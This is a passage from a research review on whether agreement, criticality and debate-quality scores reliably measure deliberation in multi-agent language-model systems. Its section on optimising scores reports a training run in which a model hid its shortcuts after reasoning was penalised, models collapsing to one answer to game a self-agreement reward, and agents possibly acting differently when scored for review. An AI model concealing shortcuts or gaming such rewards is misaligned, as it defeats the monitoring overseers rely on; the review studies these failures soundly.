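This evidence links a group's phase to the quality of its decisions, and it counts against treating agreement as a sign of good deliberation. It gives less support to the idea that groups do best at the critical point, because a drop in performance on the ordered side doesn't establish a peak at the boundary.

The measures of bias and performance also overlap. Okawa compared each portfolio's return with the global market over about five weeks, from 7 December 2025 to 12 January 2026, which Okawa acknowledges is a short period. If US shares lag the world market in those weeks, a portfolio full of them will do badly however carefully the agents discussed it. Likewise, if human raters mostly prefer GPT-4's answers, a GPT-3.5 judge that favours its own answers must lose accuracy.

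Low temperature can produce a biased consensus without any conformity. If conformity is zero and the bias is 0.2, the formula gives a 60 to 40 split at a temperature of one and a 98 to 2 split at 0.1. On a task about gender stereotypes, Okawa's estimates of conformity for the GPT models were negative. The bias in the investment and judging tasks grew in the first rounds, so the exchange between agents probably had some effect there. But the final alignment doesn't show how much of the consensus came from the exchange and how much from a preference all the agents already had.

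### Larger groups, more certain outcomes

The threshold in Okawa's model also depends on the number of agents, because an agent that reads more colleagues is under more pressure to conform. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies size directly with a game in which agents never see the whole group. In each encounter, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Each agent gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. Agents remember their last five encounters.

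An agent can have 1,365 different memories in this game. For each memory, Flint and colleagues extracted each model's probability of choosing either word, then used the stored probabilities to simulate large groups. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but larger groups came to favour "African" more reliably.

| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on "African" |
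|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents (Llama with "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (Qwen with "Black" and "White"). Interaction could also reverse a preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

Almost all of these groups reached consensus, so a final agreement rate would have been the same for three agents and for a thousand. Group size changed only how predictable the answer was. An operator who reruns a large group and gets the same answer each time may take this as confirmation, when a shared bias could be producing it. Neither word was correct in the game, so the results don't show how often a shared bias has this effect on questions with a right answer. They do show that a threshold set for ten agents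 may not suit a hundred, and that the difference depends on the model and the question.

### The same question, a different recommendation

Small committees that exchange arguments can have the opposite problem. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had five agents discuss policy scenarios for 20 rounds and state after each round how strongly they favoured each of three options. They measured the average distance between the committees' preferences across repeated runs. If the logarithm of that distance rises in a straight line, the slope is the rate at which the runs diverge.

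A slope of zero is the boundary between discussions that dampen small differences and discussions that amplify them. It is therefore similar to a branching ratio of one, but it applies to differences between runs instead of bursts of activity. The table gives the slopes for one health scenario, with about 20 runs per committee. All the runs in each row of the table used the same settings and a temperature of zero.

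| Committee | Slope | Growth in distance from round 3 to round 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.022 | 1.5 times |
| One model, with roles | 0.054 | 2.5 times |
| Several models, no roles | 0.095 | 5.0 times |
| Several models, with roles | 0.052 | 2.4 times |

These committees used commercial models over the internet, where hidden variation in the provider's systems can make identical requests produce different text. To remove this variation, Shimao and colleagues also ran Qwen2.5-7B on their own hardware, where repeating a request exactly produced the same text. They then gave the committee 20 versions of each scenario that differed only in wording or formatting. The discussions still diverged and often ended in different recommendations. In the most sensitive scenarios, agents that judged the case once, without discussion, were often less affected by these changes.

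The divergence seems to arise partly because agents keep reacting to old arguments. Giving them only the last three arguments instead of the last 15 slowed it in all four scenarios tested. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) traces the effects of single-token changes in a similar five-agent committee and notes that not every such change alters the final decision.

The slope measures stability, which is useful, but a committee can be stable for bad reasons. For example, a committee that recommends the first option in every scenario would never diverge. Shimao and colleagues leave the connection with accuracy to future work.

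Their result is also a problem for any index based only on a committee's settings. Two runs with the same models, roles and temperature get the same score on such an index, even if they end with different recommendations. If the question has one right answer, at most one of those recommendations is correct, so the index can't certify both.

### A score built from cascades

An index based on cascades could, in principle, describe what happened during a run. Bessone and Plantec (2026), in *Emergent Macro-Criticality from Micro-Critical Agents*, give an explicit formula for one:

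score = |size exponent − 1.5| + |duration exponent − 2| + two fit errors

The first two terms measure how far the fitted avalanche exponents are from the theoretical values of 1.5 and 2. Each fit error is the largest gap between the observed cumulative distribution and the fitted one. A lower score means a closer match.

The agents in this study are simulated and aren't language models. Each of the 256 agents has a fixed position, a light, and a network of 64 artificial neurons that controls whether the light comes on. Each agent sees only the lights within a certain radius. An avalanche starts when the first light comes on and ends when all the lights are off. Tuning each agent's network to its own critical point was not enough to make the group's avalanches look critical, because activity also had to be able to spread between agents.

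For each radius, Bessone and Plantec looked for the internal setting with the lowest score. The scores below are calculated from the exponents and fit errors they report.

| Vision radius | Size exponent | Duration exponent | Sum of fit errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 1.69 | 2.02 | 0.061 | 0.271 |
| 50 | 1.74 | 1.96 | 0.068 | 0.348 |
| 100 | 1.65 | 1.89 | 0.036 | 0.296 |

The group with a radius of 35 has the best score, but most of its agents can't reach one another. The network only becomes connected at a radius of about 47, and below that it consists of separate clusters that confine every cascade. Bessone and Plantec warn that their score is based on total activity and doesn't measure how far that activity spreads. They call the score a heuristic and say that a low value doesn't establish a critical point. In a discussion, several cliques that never read one another could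 score better than a group in which every argument reaches everyone.

They are similarly careful about their branching ratio, which divides the total activity after the first step by the total activity before the last step. If the numbers of active lights are 1, 3, 5, 4, 2 and 0, the ratio is 14 ÷ 15, or 0.93. A longer run with the same start and end and a total activity of 1,000 would give 0.999, because the two sums differ only in their first and last terms. In a debate where three agents each post once per round, the format fixes the ratio at exactly one, whatever they write.

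### Heavy tails almost everywhere

In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) counted cascades among real language models. They recorded more than 1.5 million events in groups of 8 to 512 agents that worked on coding, planning, reasoning and question answering. An event is one step in which an agent delegates a subtask, revises a claim, contradicts one, or merges several into one. A cascade contains everything that follows from a single original claim.

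Most cascades were small, but a few were very large, with up to 1,320 events. Their sizes followed a power law with an exponent of 2.22, up to a limit set by the agents' memory and budget. Within that range, a cascade ten times as large is about 166 times as rare. The exponents for each kind of event were also mostly between two and three, across tasks, communication networks, group sizes and model families.

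Venkatesh and Cui describe this activity as "near criticality" because each claim leads to about one new claim. It would not seem near critical on Bessone and Plantec's score, because the difference between 2.22 and 1.5 alone adds 0.72, more than twice any total in their table. Whether these groups count as critical therefore depends on which definition an operator uses.

A pattern that appears almost everywhere also can't separate good discussions from bad ones. If sound and flawed runs have the same exponent, the exponent's AUROC for telling them apart is 50. The exponents did vary somewhat, with heavier tails for planning in densely connected networks than for question answering in a chain, but that variation reflects the task and the network layout. Venkatesh and Cui's explanation for the tails doesn't involve quality either. Agents tend to return to claims that are already active, which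 makes those claims more active, and this would happen whether the claims were true or false.

The contents of the cascades were more informative than the shape of their distribution. The next table compares a typical cascade with the largest ones.

| Share of events | Median cascade | Largest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Delegating | 30% | 45% |
| Contradicting | 21% | 34% |
| Merging | 19% | 8% |

As cascades grow, agents open new lines of work faster than they merge existing ones. Task success was highest at moderate levels of activity, and 68% of the most intense runs failed. Among the most intense runs, those that failed had more contradiction and less merging than those that succeeded. Venkatesh and Cui conclude that large groups fail because they expand their work faster than they integrate it.

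They tested this with an intervention called Deficit-Triggered Integration. For each cascade, a program uses the number of events so far to estimate how many merges should have happened, then subtracts the number that did. If the shortfall exceeds a limit, the agents must combine their open lines of work into one claim before they continue. The limit is one standard deviation above the average shortfall at which cascades ended in earlier runs without the intervention.

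Success rose by about 2% for question answering in a chain and about 12% for planning in dense networks. These are relative gains, so a rise of 12% would take a success rate of 50% to 56%. The largest cascades became smaller, but the heavy-tailed pattern remained. An operator who watched only for that pattern, the supposed signature of criticality, would therefore have missed the improvement.

The share of merges looks like a better warning sign than the exponent. But it needs its own test on individual discussions, because a merge can discard a correct minority claim. Task difficulty may also explain part of the pattern, since hard tasks probably produce both more activity and more failures.

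### Stress in single agents

*World Model Science* compares a warning sign with task difficulty, although it studies agents that work alone. The researchers reconstruct what an agent's actions imply about the state of its task and compare this with the true state at every step. An avalanche is an unbroken run of steps in which the two differ by more than a fixed threshold. An operator couldn't measure avalanches from a transcript alone, because that requires knowing the true state.

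In a controlled puzzle with 64 steps, the researchers added stress from outside, and its level predicted whether the agent's picture of the task would collapse with an AUROC of 97.9. In a customer-service test where stress arose naturally, early signs of it predicted later mistakes with an AUROC of only 61.6. Task difficulty predicted the mistakes about as well, and adding the stress measure improved the prediction only slightly.

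The gap between 97.9 and 61.6 is a good reason to distrust results from artificial stress. Pushing some agents much harder than others creates two groups that are easy to tell apart, whereas agents in normal use differ less and fail for many reasons. The study found that a simple model in which an error tends to persist from one step to the next explains part of the avalanche pattern. It concludes that the evidence does not support "a universal or sharply defined critical regime".

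It also found that agents often kept taking valid steps after losing track of the overall task. A monitor that checks only whether each message reasonably responds to the previous one could therefore approve a group discussion that had already gone wrong.

### Criticality and the quality of a group's reasoning

None of these studies calculates a criticality index for each discussion among language models and compares it with how well the agents reasoned. Okawa comes close by measuring performance at different temperatures, but temperature doesn't distinguish between debates run at the same setting. Venkatesh and Cui compare success with the amount of activity and the share of merges, not with distance from a critical point.

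A direct comparison would be difficult because a single consultation produces too little data. Bessone and Plantec had between 1,165 and 8,964 avalanches for each pair of exponents in their table, and they still list limited data as a weakness. Nguyen and colleagues' medical consultation uses nine model calls, so even if every call started its own cascade, there would be far too few to fit a power law. An operator could pool hundreds of consultations to get a usable exponent, but it would describe the whole system rather than any one consultation.

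## What happens when the score becomes the target

Researchers measured most of the scores discussed so far on groups that nobody had adjusted to score well. Once an operator uses a score to certify discussions, people have a reason to raise it, which may weaken its link to sound discussion. This is known as the Goodhart effect. It can happen when designers keep the prompts and models that score best, or when training rewards agents for a high score. It can also happen when a rule, such as stopping once all agents agree, makes the score nearly the same for every question.

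### Choosing the prompt with the best score

Suppose a designer tries 20 prompts and keeps the one with the highest agreement rate. That rate depends partly on how well the agents reason under a prompt and partly on how readily they conform to one another. If the two parts are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally across prompts, about half of the winner's lead over the average prompt comes from conformity. If conformity has three times the standard deviation of reasoning quality, about nine tenths of the lead does. The agents probably still reason somewhat better under the winning prompt than under the average one, but the designer will overestimate the improvement. If conformity also makes answers worse, the winning prompt can easily be worse than the average one.

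A few sentences in a prompt can greatly change how much agents agree. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) ran debates between three different models. Each agent answered alone, then revised its answer twice after reading the others' responses. The researchers added a passage to the agents' instructions describing how the agents relate to one another, and changed nothing else in the task or protocol. One version described how favourably the agents regard each other, another how far they trust each other's statements, and a third, called influence, how they respond to each other's opinions and proposals.

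The table shows the effect of changing influence from fully negative to fully positive for a team of three open-weight models on 1,000 exam questions. The first three rows are shares of the questions on which the agents initially disagreed.

| | Negative influence | Positive influence |
|---|---|---|
| Ended in consensus | 33.8% | 76.9% |
| Ended in a right consensus | 22.6% | 44.9% |
| Ended in a wrong consensus | 11.2% | 32.0% |
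| Share of consensuses that were right | 66.9% | 58.4% |

Right and wrong consensus both became more common, and nearly half of the added consensus was wrong. The comparison is slightly rough because the passage was there from the first answer, so the two conditions began with different sets of disagreements. Few of the groups that reached a wrong consensus had started with a right majority. Most probably started with a wrong majority or no majority, and now settled unanimously on a wrong answer.

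Open-weight teams were more accurate with positive relations than with negative ones in all six comparisons. But in 10 of 12 comparisons, positive relations made teams less accurate than a prompt that didn't mention relations. A designer who tested only the two relational prompts would have chosen the positive one and usually ended up with a less accurate system than the original.

The pattern also varied between models and tasks. In the GPT teams, consensus on questions with right answers was higher under positive relations than negative ones in only one of six comparisons. On a set of graduate-level science questions, a consensus was more often right under positive regard and trust, but less often under positive influence. Even telling the agents that their relations were neutral lowered consensus and accuracy in all 12 comparisons with the unmodified prompt. A threshold for the agreement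 rate may therefore stop being valid after someone edits a sentence in the prompt that has nothing to do with the evidence.

On some tasks, convergence is close to the goal. Shen and colleagues also ran a simulation in which agents share a fishing ground and must limit their combined catch, and positive relations generally helped the agents preserve the stock. For questions with right answers, the researchers advise designers to select prompts by accuracy on questions with known answers and to report agreement alongside accuracy.

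Designers can move the other families of score just as easily. Telling agents to vary their vocabulary would raise word-overlap diversity without changing any agent's view, and changing the sampling temperature can shift a group between order and disorder.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Training can optimize a score much harder than a designer can by comparing 20 prompts. The clearest experiments train a single model, so they involve no discussion, but the reward is an agreement score. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. Answers that match it get a reward of one, all others get zero, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. If 40 of the 64 answers are "12" and 24 are "15", "12" gets the reward even when the right answer is 15.

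On the 2024 problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% after it trained on the problems without seeing their answers. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. The trained models could also beat the majority vote of the model they started from, so they had learned to do more than repeat its most common answers.

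Gains like these can occur even when the score loses all its information. In an invented example, a model faces 100 questions with two possible answers each and is trained until it always gives the answer it originally gave more often.

| Questions | Right before | Agreement before | Right after | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 easier ones | 80% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 harder ones | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
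| All 100 | 68% | 74% | 70% | 100% |

Training makes the model slightly more accurate but makes agreement useless for monitoring. Before training, agreement was higher on every question where the majority was right than on any question where it was wrong, which gives an AUROC of 100. After training, agreement is the same on every question, and the AUROC falls to 50, which is no better than chance.

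In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of reward and trained for longer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on three collections of mathematics problems and tested it on other problems. With each collection, the model's accuracy peaked at about twice its level before training. With two of them, the peak roughly matched that of a model trained on the correct answers.

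On the third and hardest collection, with 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. When the model was trained on the correct answers instead, it kept improving past that point. Accuracy collapsed as the reward, which measured how often the model's answers agreed with one another, suddenly jumped. By then, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. The same collapse happened on one of the easier collections when training went on long enough.

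This outcome is unsurprising, because a model that gives the same answer to every question earns the maximum reward: its answers always agree. A group of agents trained to agree could do the same, whatever they wrote to each other along the way. These experiments used one small model on mathematics, so it is unknown how quickly a group would learn to do this.

Anyone who read a few of the collapsed model's answers would notice the problem, so a milder result from the same study is more worrying for a monitor. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model directly on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, its accuracy stayed high, but for nearly every problem it came to give the same answer on every attempt. Agreement was then close to its maximum whether the answer was right or wrong, much as in the invented example.

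They also found several ways to prevent or delay the collapse. They could stop training near the peak by checking accuracy on 1% of the problems, for which they kept the correct answers. They could also fix the majority answers before training, so that the model couldn't raise its reward by changing what counted as correct. Training on only the easiest third of the problems, identified by the size of the model's majority, delayed the collapse considerably. This is a point in favour of agreement, since the score helped to select good training material.

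Later research has mostly concerned which majority answers deserve a reward. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a vote keeps only the most common of dozens of answers, and that this answer may reflect a systematic bias. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how such a bias grows. A popular wrong answer is rewarded, so the model gives it more often, and it wins the next vote by a larger margin. Checking answers with outside tools can break this cycle.

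*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting can amplify noise when the consensus is weak. Its method rewards only answers that meet a strict standard of agreement and labels some others as wrong. This should help against narrow, accidental majorities, but it can't catch a mistake that nearly all the samples share. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the field still lacks a formal account of when majority-vote labels can be trusted.

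### Stopping when everyone agrees

A score can also become uninformative without any tuning or training. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) examines a published medical system in which one model answers a multiple-choice question eight times. If the answers differ, the system searches a medical library for evidence on the conflict, and the model answers eight more times after reading the documents and the earlier answers. The process stops when all eight answers agree or after eight rounds.

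Final agreement therefore equals 1 for every question on which the answers converge. For Qwen3-8B, the table compares the AUROC of final agreement and first-round agreement in separating right from wrong final answers.

| Question set | First-round agreement | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.7 | 51.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 69.8 | 50.4 |
| MedMCQA | 64.0 | 50.7 |

Similarly, if a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, the room's temperature no longer shows how cold it is outside, but the amount of fuel used still does. In the medical system, the number of rounds corresponds to the fuel used. On MedQA, 13.4% of answers were wrong when the model was unanimous in the first round, rising to 58.2% for questions that finished in the fourth. An operator who saw only the final vote would treat both kinds of question as equally safe.

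Stopping at a unanimous vote is reasonable, since more rounds cost money and the agents have nothing left to resolve. But it would be a mistake to then present their agreement as evidence of confidence.

The prompt for later rounds also contributes to the near-chance result. It tells the model to answer "towards lower entropy", meaning with less uncertainty, so the system encourages convergence as well as stopping when it occurs. Nguyen and colleagues note that part of the result follows from the stopping rule. But final agreement also fell almost to chance in their own protocol, which has no such rule, so removing the rule alone would probably not restore the score.

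### A penalty on written reasoning

The best recent example from an AI company concerns one model, not a group. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model.

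Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, the model's use of terms related to shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

An operator who counted open mentions would have seen a large improvement while the problem grew. The penalty taught the model to write less about shortcuts, which was easier than giving them up. Similarly, if designers penalised agents for open dissent in debates, the agents might record fewer objections but make as many mistakes as before. This extrapolates from a single model, but Ni and Zou's finding that agents can adopt the majority's answer while still computing a step towards their own makes it plausible.

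### Can a score stay informative if nobody optimises it?

A defender of single scores can answer that all these failures come from misuse, and that a score kept out of training and selection would keep its value. Google's report gives this some direct support. In a comparable run after the reasoning was hidden, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests pressure on the reasoning had caused the fall. Nguyen and colleagues similarly describe the information in their agents' votes as "masked rather than destroyed", because the first votes are still in the record.

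The reply is right but incomplete. It gives operators a practical rule, which is to record the first votes without rewarding anyone for making them agree. The rule is harder to follow than it looks, because a designer who checks the agreement rate every week and revises the prompts whenever it drops is optimising it by hand. Screening can create the same pressure. If a hospital's managers judge a system by how few questions it refers to clinicians, its designers have a reason to raise the score that prevents referrals.

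An operator may also have no control over how a model was trained. If the supplier rewarded the model for matching its own majority answers, separate answers from that model may agree on nearly everything before any discussion begins, and the first votes would then carry much less information. Agents might also behave differently if they recognise that a score determines whether anyone reviews their work.

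A score can be unreliable even if nobody has optimised it. In the MedQA experiment, the agents cast their first-round votes before any exchange and before the stopping rule could affect them, yet 100 of the 746 unanimous votes were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a much harder set of expert-level questions, the first-round votes were unanimous on 29% of questions and wrong on 79% of those. Keeping the score out of training and selection protects whatever value it has for screening, but the score still can't certify that the agents are deliberating well.

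Retesting a score after each change of model or prompt takes many questions with known answers. If about 13% of unanimous answers are wrong, estimating that rate to within three percentage points with 95% confidence takes roughly 500 unanimous answers. The designers also must not tune the system on those questions, or the test will become another target.

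## Several measures together, and tests by intervention

Each score so far may have failed because the operator used it alone. A monitor that passed a discussion only when several scores were good might catch both conformity, which an agreement rate can't reveal, and lost facts, which stance entropy can't reveal.

In the invented example of 1,000 discussions, 100 of them flawed, suppose an operator has three checks, each of which catches 60 of the flawed discussions and passes 95% of the sound ones. If the checks make unrelated mistakes, about 6 flawed and 772 sound discussions pass all three, so 0.8% of the discussions that pass are flawed. If the checks all make the same mistakes, 40 flawed discussions pass and the share is 4.5%, the same as with one check. Several weak scores could therefore support a certificate if they fail on different discussions, but scores that all use the same votes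 will probably share many of their failures.

A second measure helped in Flechtner's comparison of AI groups with citizen assemblies. AQuA, a program that scores transcripts on much the same qualities as the Discourse Quality Index, gave the AI groups 2.94 out of 4 and a human forum 2.98. An operator with only the AQuA score would have seen almost no difference between them. But the AI groups gained much less than people on the Deliberative Reason Index. Their score rose by about 0.24 on a question about a bridge in Fremantle and fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala. Under Flechtner's three-part test, a group can't make up for poor reasoning with good manners, as it could if the scores were averaged.

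### Four measures of a debate

*A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) proposes four measures of how a debate unfolds. In each round, every agent states a stance from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and gives its reasons. A separate language model reads each message along with the earlier turns and rates the reasoning from 0 to 1.

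Engagement is high when agents change their stances and justify the changes well:

engagement = average of (rating of the reasoning × size of the change in stance)

The average covers every agent in every round after the first. Responsiveness is the share of moves towards the group, which Pitre and colleagues also weight by the quality of the reasoning. A move counts if

distance from new stance to the others' previous average < distance from old stance to that average

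Influence asymmetry shows whether one agent dominates. An agent earns credit whenever another agent moves closer to its previous stance, multiplied by the rating of the other agent's reasoning. If p is an agent's share of all the credit, then

asymmetry = 1 − (−Σ p log p) ÷ log (number of agents)

This is zero when all agents have equal influence and one when a single agent has all of it. Balance is high when a group converges gradually and steadily:

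balance = (1 − largest fall in spread in one round ÷ total fall in spread) × (1 − reversals ÷ (rounds − 2))

The spread is the standard deviation of the stances, and a reversal is a change from converging to diverging or back.

In this short debate, every message has a rating of 0.8.

| Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | −2 | 0 | 2 |

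The stances change by a total of six points. Multiplying by 0.8 and dividing by six (three agents, two chances each to change) gives an engagement of 0.8. The spread falls from 1.63 to 0.82 and then to zero, so half of the fall happens in each round and balance is 0.5. Agent A gets credit for all four moves and B for one of them, so the shares of credit are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and asymmetry is 0.54.

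C moves towards the others in both rounds, so both of its moves are responsive. Neither of B's moves is responsive, because B starts each round exactly at the average of A and C and moves away from that average when A persuades it.

Balance also has a maximum that depends on the number of rounds. A group that converges in three rounds can't score above 0.5, because at least half of the fall must happen in one of the two steps between rounds. Over five rounds, the maximum is 0.75. If nobody changes position, the formula gives a perfect balance of one but engagement is zero, which is a good reason to read the two measures together.

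### Persuasion or conformity

On multiple-choice questions, Pitre and colleagues count a switch as responsive if the new answer has more support among the other agents than the old one. When three agents start with B, B and D, this rule favours the majority. The table compares two possible endings, again with ratings of 0.8 and support counted in the previous round.

| | All three end at B | All three end at D |
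|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Responsive switches | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 |
| Influence asymmetry | 0.37 | 1 |

If D is right, the second debate is the kind of correction designers hope for, but it scores worse on responsiveness and asymmetry. Each agent that starts at B sees one colleague at B and one at D, so D never has more support. Pitre and colleagues accept that unequal influence can be desirable when one agent knows the answer. They therefore gave their agents complementary roles, such as sceptic and evidence reader, and intend the measures mainly for debates in which each agent has something to contribute.

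Only the rating of the reasoning can distinguish an agent that was persuaded from one that conformed. Pitre and colleagues tested the measures by telling agents to misbehave. When agents changed their views without evidence, engagement fell by 64% but responsiveness by only 31%. The rating probably fell because the agents gave no reasons, but an agent that conforms without being told to may write plausible ones.

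Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, looked at when agents settle on a new answer. They stopped three small open models right after the models had read the other agents' messages, before they wrote any reasoning, and forced them to answer. For cases in which the agent went on to change its answer, the table shows how often the forced answer already matched its later one.

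| Model | After reading colleagues | After reconsidering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In roughly half to two thirds of the answer changes during debate, the agent was already leaning towards its new answer before it wrote the reasoning that a judge would rate. The other agents' arguments may still have influenced it. When Batra and colleagues showed Qwen the other agents' reasoning without their final answers, the odds that it preferred their answer to its own rose about 3.7-fold, compared with about 1.8-fold when it saw only the answers. A good argument may persuade an agent as it reads, but the justification the agent writes afterwards is weak evidence of that.

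### Human preferences and correct answers

Pitre and colleagues compared their measures with human judgements on 60 pairs of debates about city planning and 60 about politics. Three annotators read each pair and chose the debate with the better deliberation. The table shows how often each score favoured the debate that most annotators chose (chance is 50%). The last column gives each score's correlation with correctness on 100 exam questions. The ranges cover three models and a mixed group.

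| Score | City planning | Politics | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 53–57% | 51–55% | 0.17–0.20 |
| Language-model judge | 58–63% | 56–60% | 0.35–0.39 |
| Engagement | 61–68% | 63–67% | 0.46–0.50 |
| Responsiveness | 69–73% | 67–71% | 0.47–0.52 |
| Balance | 66–73% | 64–71% | 0.46–0.50 |
| Equality of influence (one minus asymmetry) | 70–76% | 65–70% | 0.50–0.55 |
| Average of the four | 72–75% | 70–74% | 0.52–0.57 |

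These results are good evidence that how agents interact is more informative than whether they end in agreement, but weaker evidence for using several measures. Equality of influence alone did almost as well as the average, and slightly better in two of the four city-planning comparisons. With 60 pairs, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. The average is also a single number, so most of the improvement over consensus seems to come from using better information.

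The comparison with human judgments also favours the new measures, because annotators were told to consider engagement, responsiveness, fairness of influence and coherence, which are close to what the formulas measure. Annotators told to look for missing evidence, for example, might have preferred other debates.

The link with correctness avoids this problem but has others. When most agents were wrong at first, the group recovered the right answer in 74% of high-scoring debates and 40% of low-scoring ones. Part of this gap is automatic, because a group can't recover unless an agent changes its answer, and engagement counts those changes. Accuracy also levelled off or fell at the highest values of several measures, so an operator can't assume that a higher score is better. The models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen 2.5 14B, are old by late-2026 standards.

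The measures can also conflict. In the politics debates, groups of three were more responsive than groups of seven (0.17 against 0.13), but influence was more equal in the groups of seven (0.84 against 0.66). Someone has to decide which matters more, and anyone who averages the measures makes that decision without stating it. Pitre and colleagues call the measures "diagnostic tools, not guarantees".

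### Changing what an agent reads

Their influence measure counts any movement towards an agent as that agent's influence, even if the others would have moved anyway. An experimenter can rule this out by changing one agent's message and watching how the others respond. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, does this with opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. Yang shows an agent a neighbour's opinion, set to a series of different values, and the agent restates its own opinion each time. The agent's coupling is the slope of its new opinion against the neighbour's. If raising the neighbour's opinion from 20 to 80 raises the agent's from 44 to 62, the coupling is 18 ÷ 60, or 0.3.

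Coupling was stable when Yang reworded the prompt, but it isn't purely social. DeepSeek's coupling was 0.47 when the number was attributed to a neighbour and 0.50 when it was attributed to no one. The test therefore shows how strongly an agent reacts to a number, which may have little to do with deference to a neighbour.

Yang then measured coupling in a setting closer to a real discussion, where the agent read statements from a whole group that held a different view. The table compares both kinds of coupling with the results of discussions among six copies of each model. The last column shows how far apart the copies' opinions were at the end.

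| Model | Coupling to one neighbour | Coupling to a group | Final spread of opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | 0.01 or less | 59–76 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.28 | 0.01 or less | 59–76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.01 or less | 59–76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.0 |

The one-to-one test ranked the groups backwards. An operator who wanted agents that keep their positions would have chosen Claude from that test, but the Claude groups converged the most. Coupling measured in the group predicted the outcome much better. Across sixteen models, its correlation with the final spread was −0.70 (95% confidence interval −0.87 to −0.48), so it accounted for about half of the variation in that spread.

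The backwards ranking is less certain, because it comes from only five models. Across fifteen models, the two kinds of coupling correlated at −0.48, which could still be chance (p = 0.07). Even so, there is little reason to trust a test of agents in pairs to predict how they behave in groups. Group coupling also predicts only whether agents will converge, and they can converge on a wrong answer.

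### Averaging or a fixed prior

Yang's other test asks where a consensus comes from. Agents may average their starting opinions, or they may drift towards an answer the model already favours, called its prior. The test starts the same group from different average opinions and compares where it ends. If κ is the strength of the pull towards the prior, then

final average = (1 − κ) × starting average + κ × prior

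The slope of the final average against the starting average is 1 − κ. The bias (the final average minus the starting average) is κ × (prior − starting average). The table shows an invented case with a prior of 20.

| Pull κ | Group that starts at 40 ends at | Group that starts at 80 ends at | Slope | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 80 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 50 | 0.5 | −20 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 | −40 |

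A slope near one and a bias near zero mean that the group averaged its opinions, while a slope near zero means that it would have reached the same final opinion whatever opinions it started with.

On debatable claims, such as whether remote work is good, all four models in this test averaged. On the claim that the Earth is flat, Claude groups had a slope of −0.07 and a bias of −46.2. Claude alone rated the claim at about 2, and the groups started at about 48 on average, so moving all the way to that prior would give a bias of about −46.

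The end of the scale might have distorted that result, because an opinion can't fall below zero. Yang therefore also used facts with answers away from the ends, such as the share of the Earth's surface covered by water. Qwen groups that started at 15 and groups that started at 90 both moved to about the correct answer of 71%, so the slope of final opinion against starting opinion was zero.

Yang calls averaging "real" consensus and the pull of a prior an "artifact". These labels describe the source of a consensus, not its quality. Gemini groups averaged even on the flat-Earth claim, with a bias of −0.2, so a group that started out believing it would have kept believing it. The Claude groups' consensus was right, although it was an artifact in Yang's terms. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) also models agents that return to an opinion of their own, much like the anchors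 in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, and the pull is the same whether or not that opinion is correct. In the paper's medical tests, the group's final average favoured the right diagnosis in 43% to 57% of runs, depending on the model.

The slope is still useful for deciding whether to hold a discussion. If it is near zero, asking one agent would give about the same answer for less money. But measuring the slope requires repeated runs with assigned starting opinions, so it describes how a system behaves on a type of question and can't be calculated from one live discussion.

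### Sets of answers with guaranteed coverage

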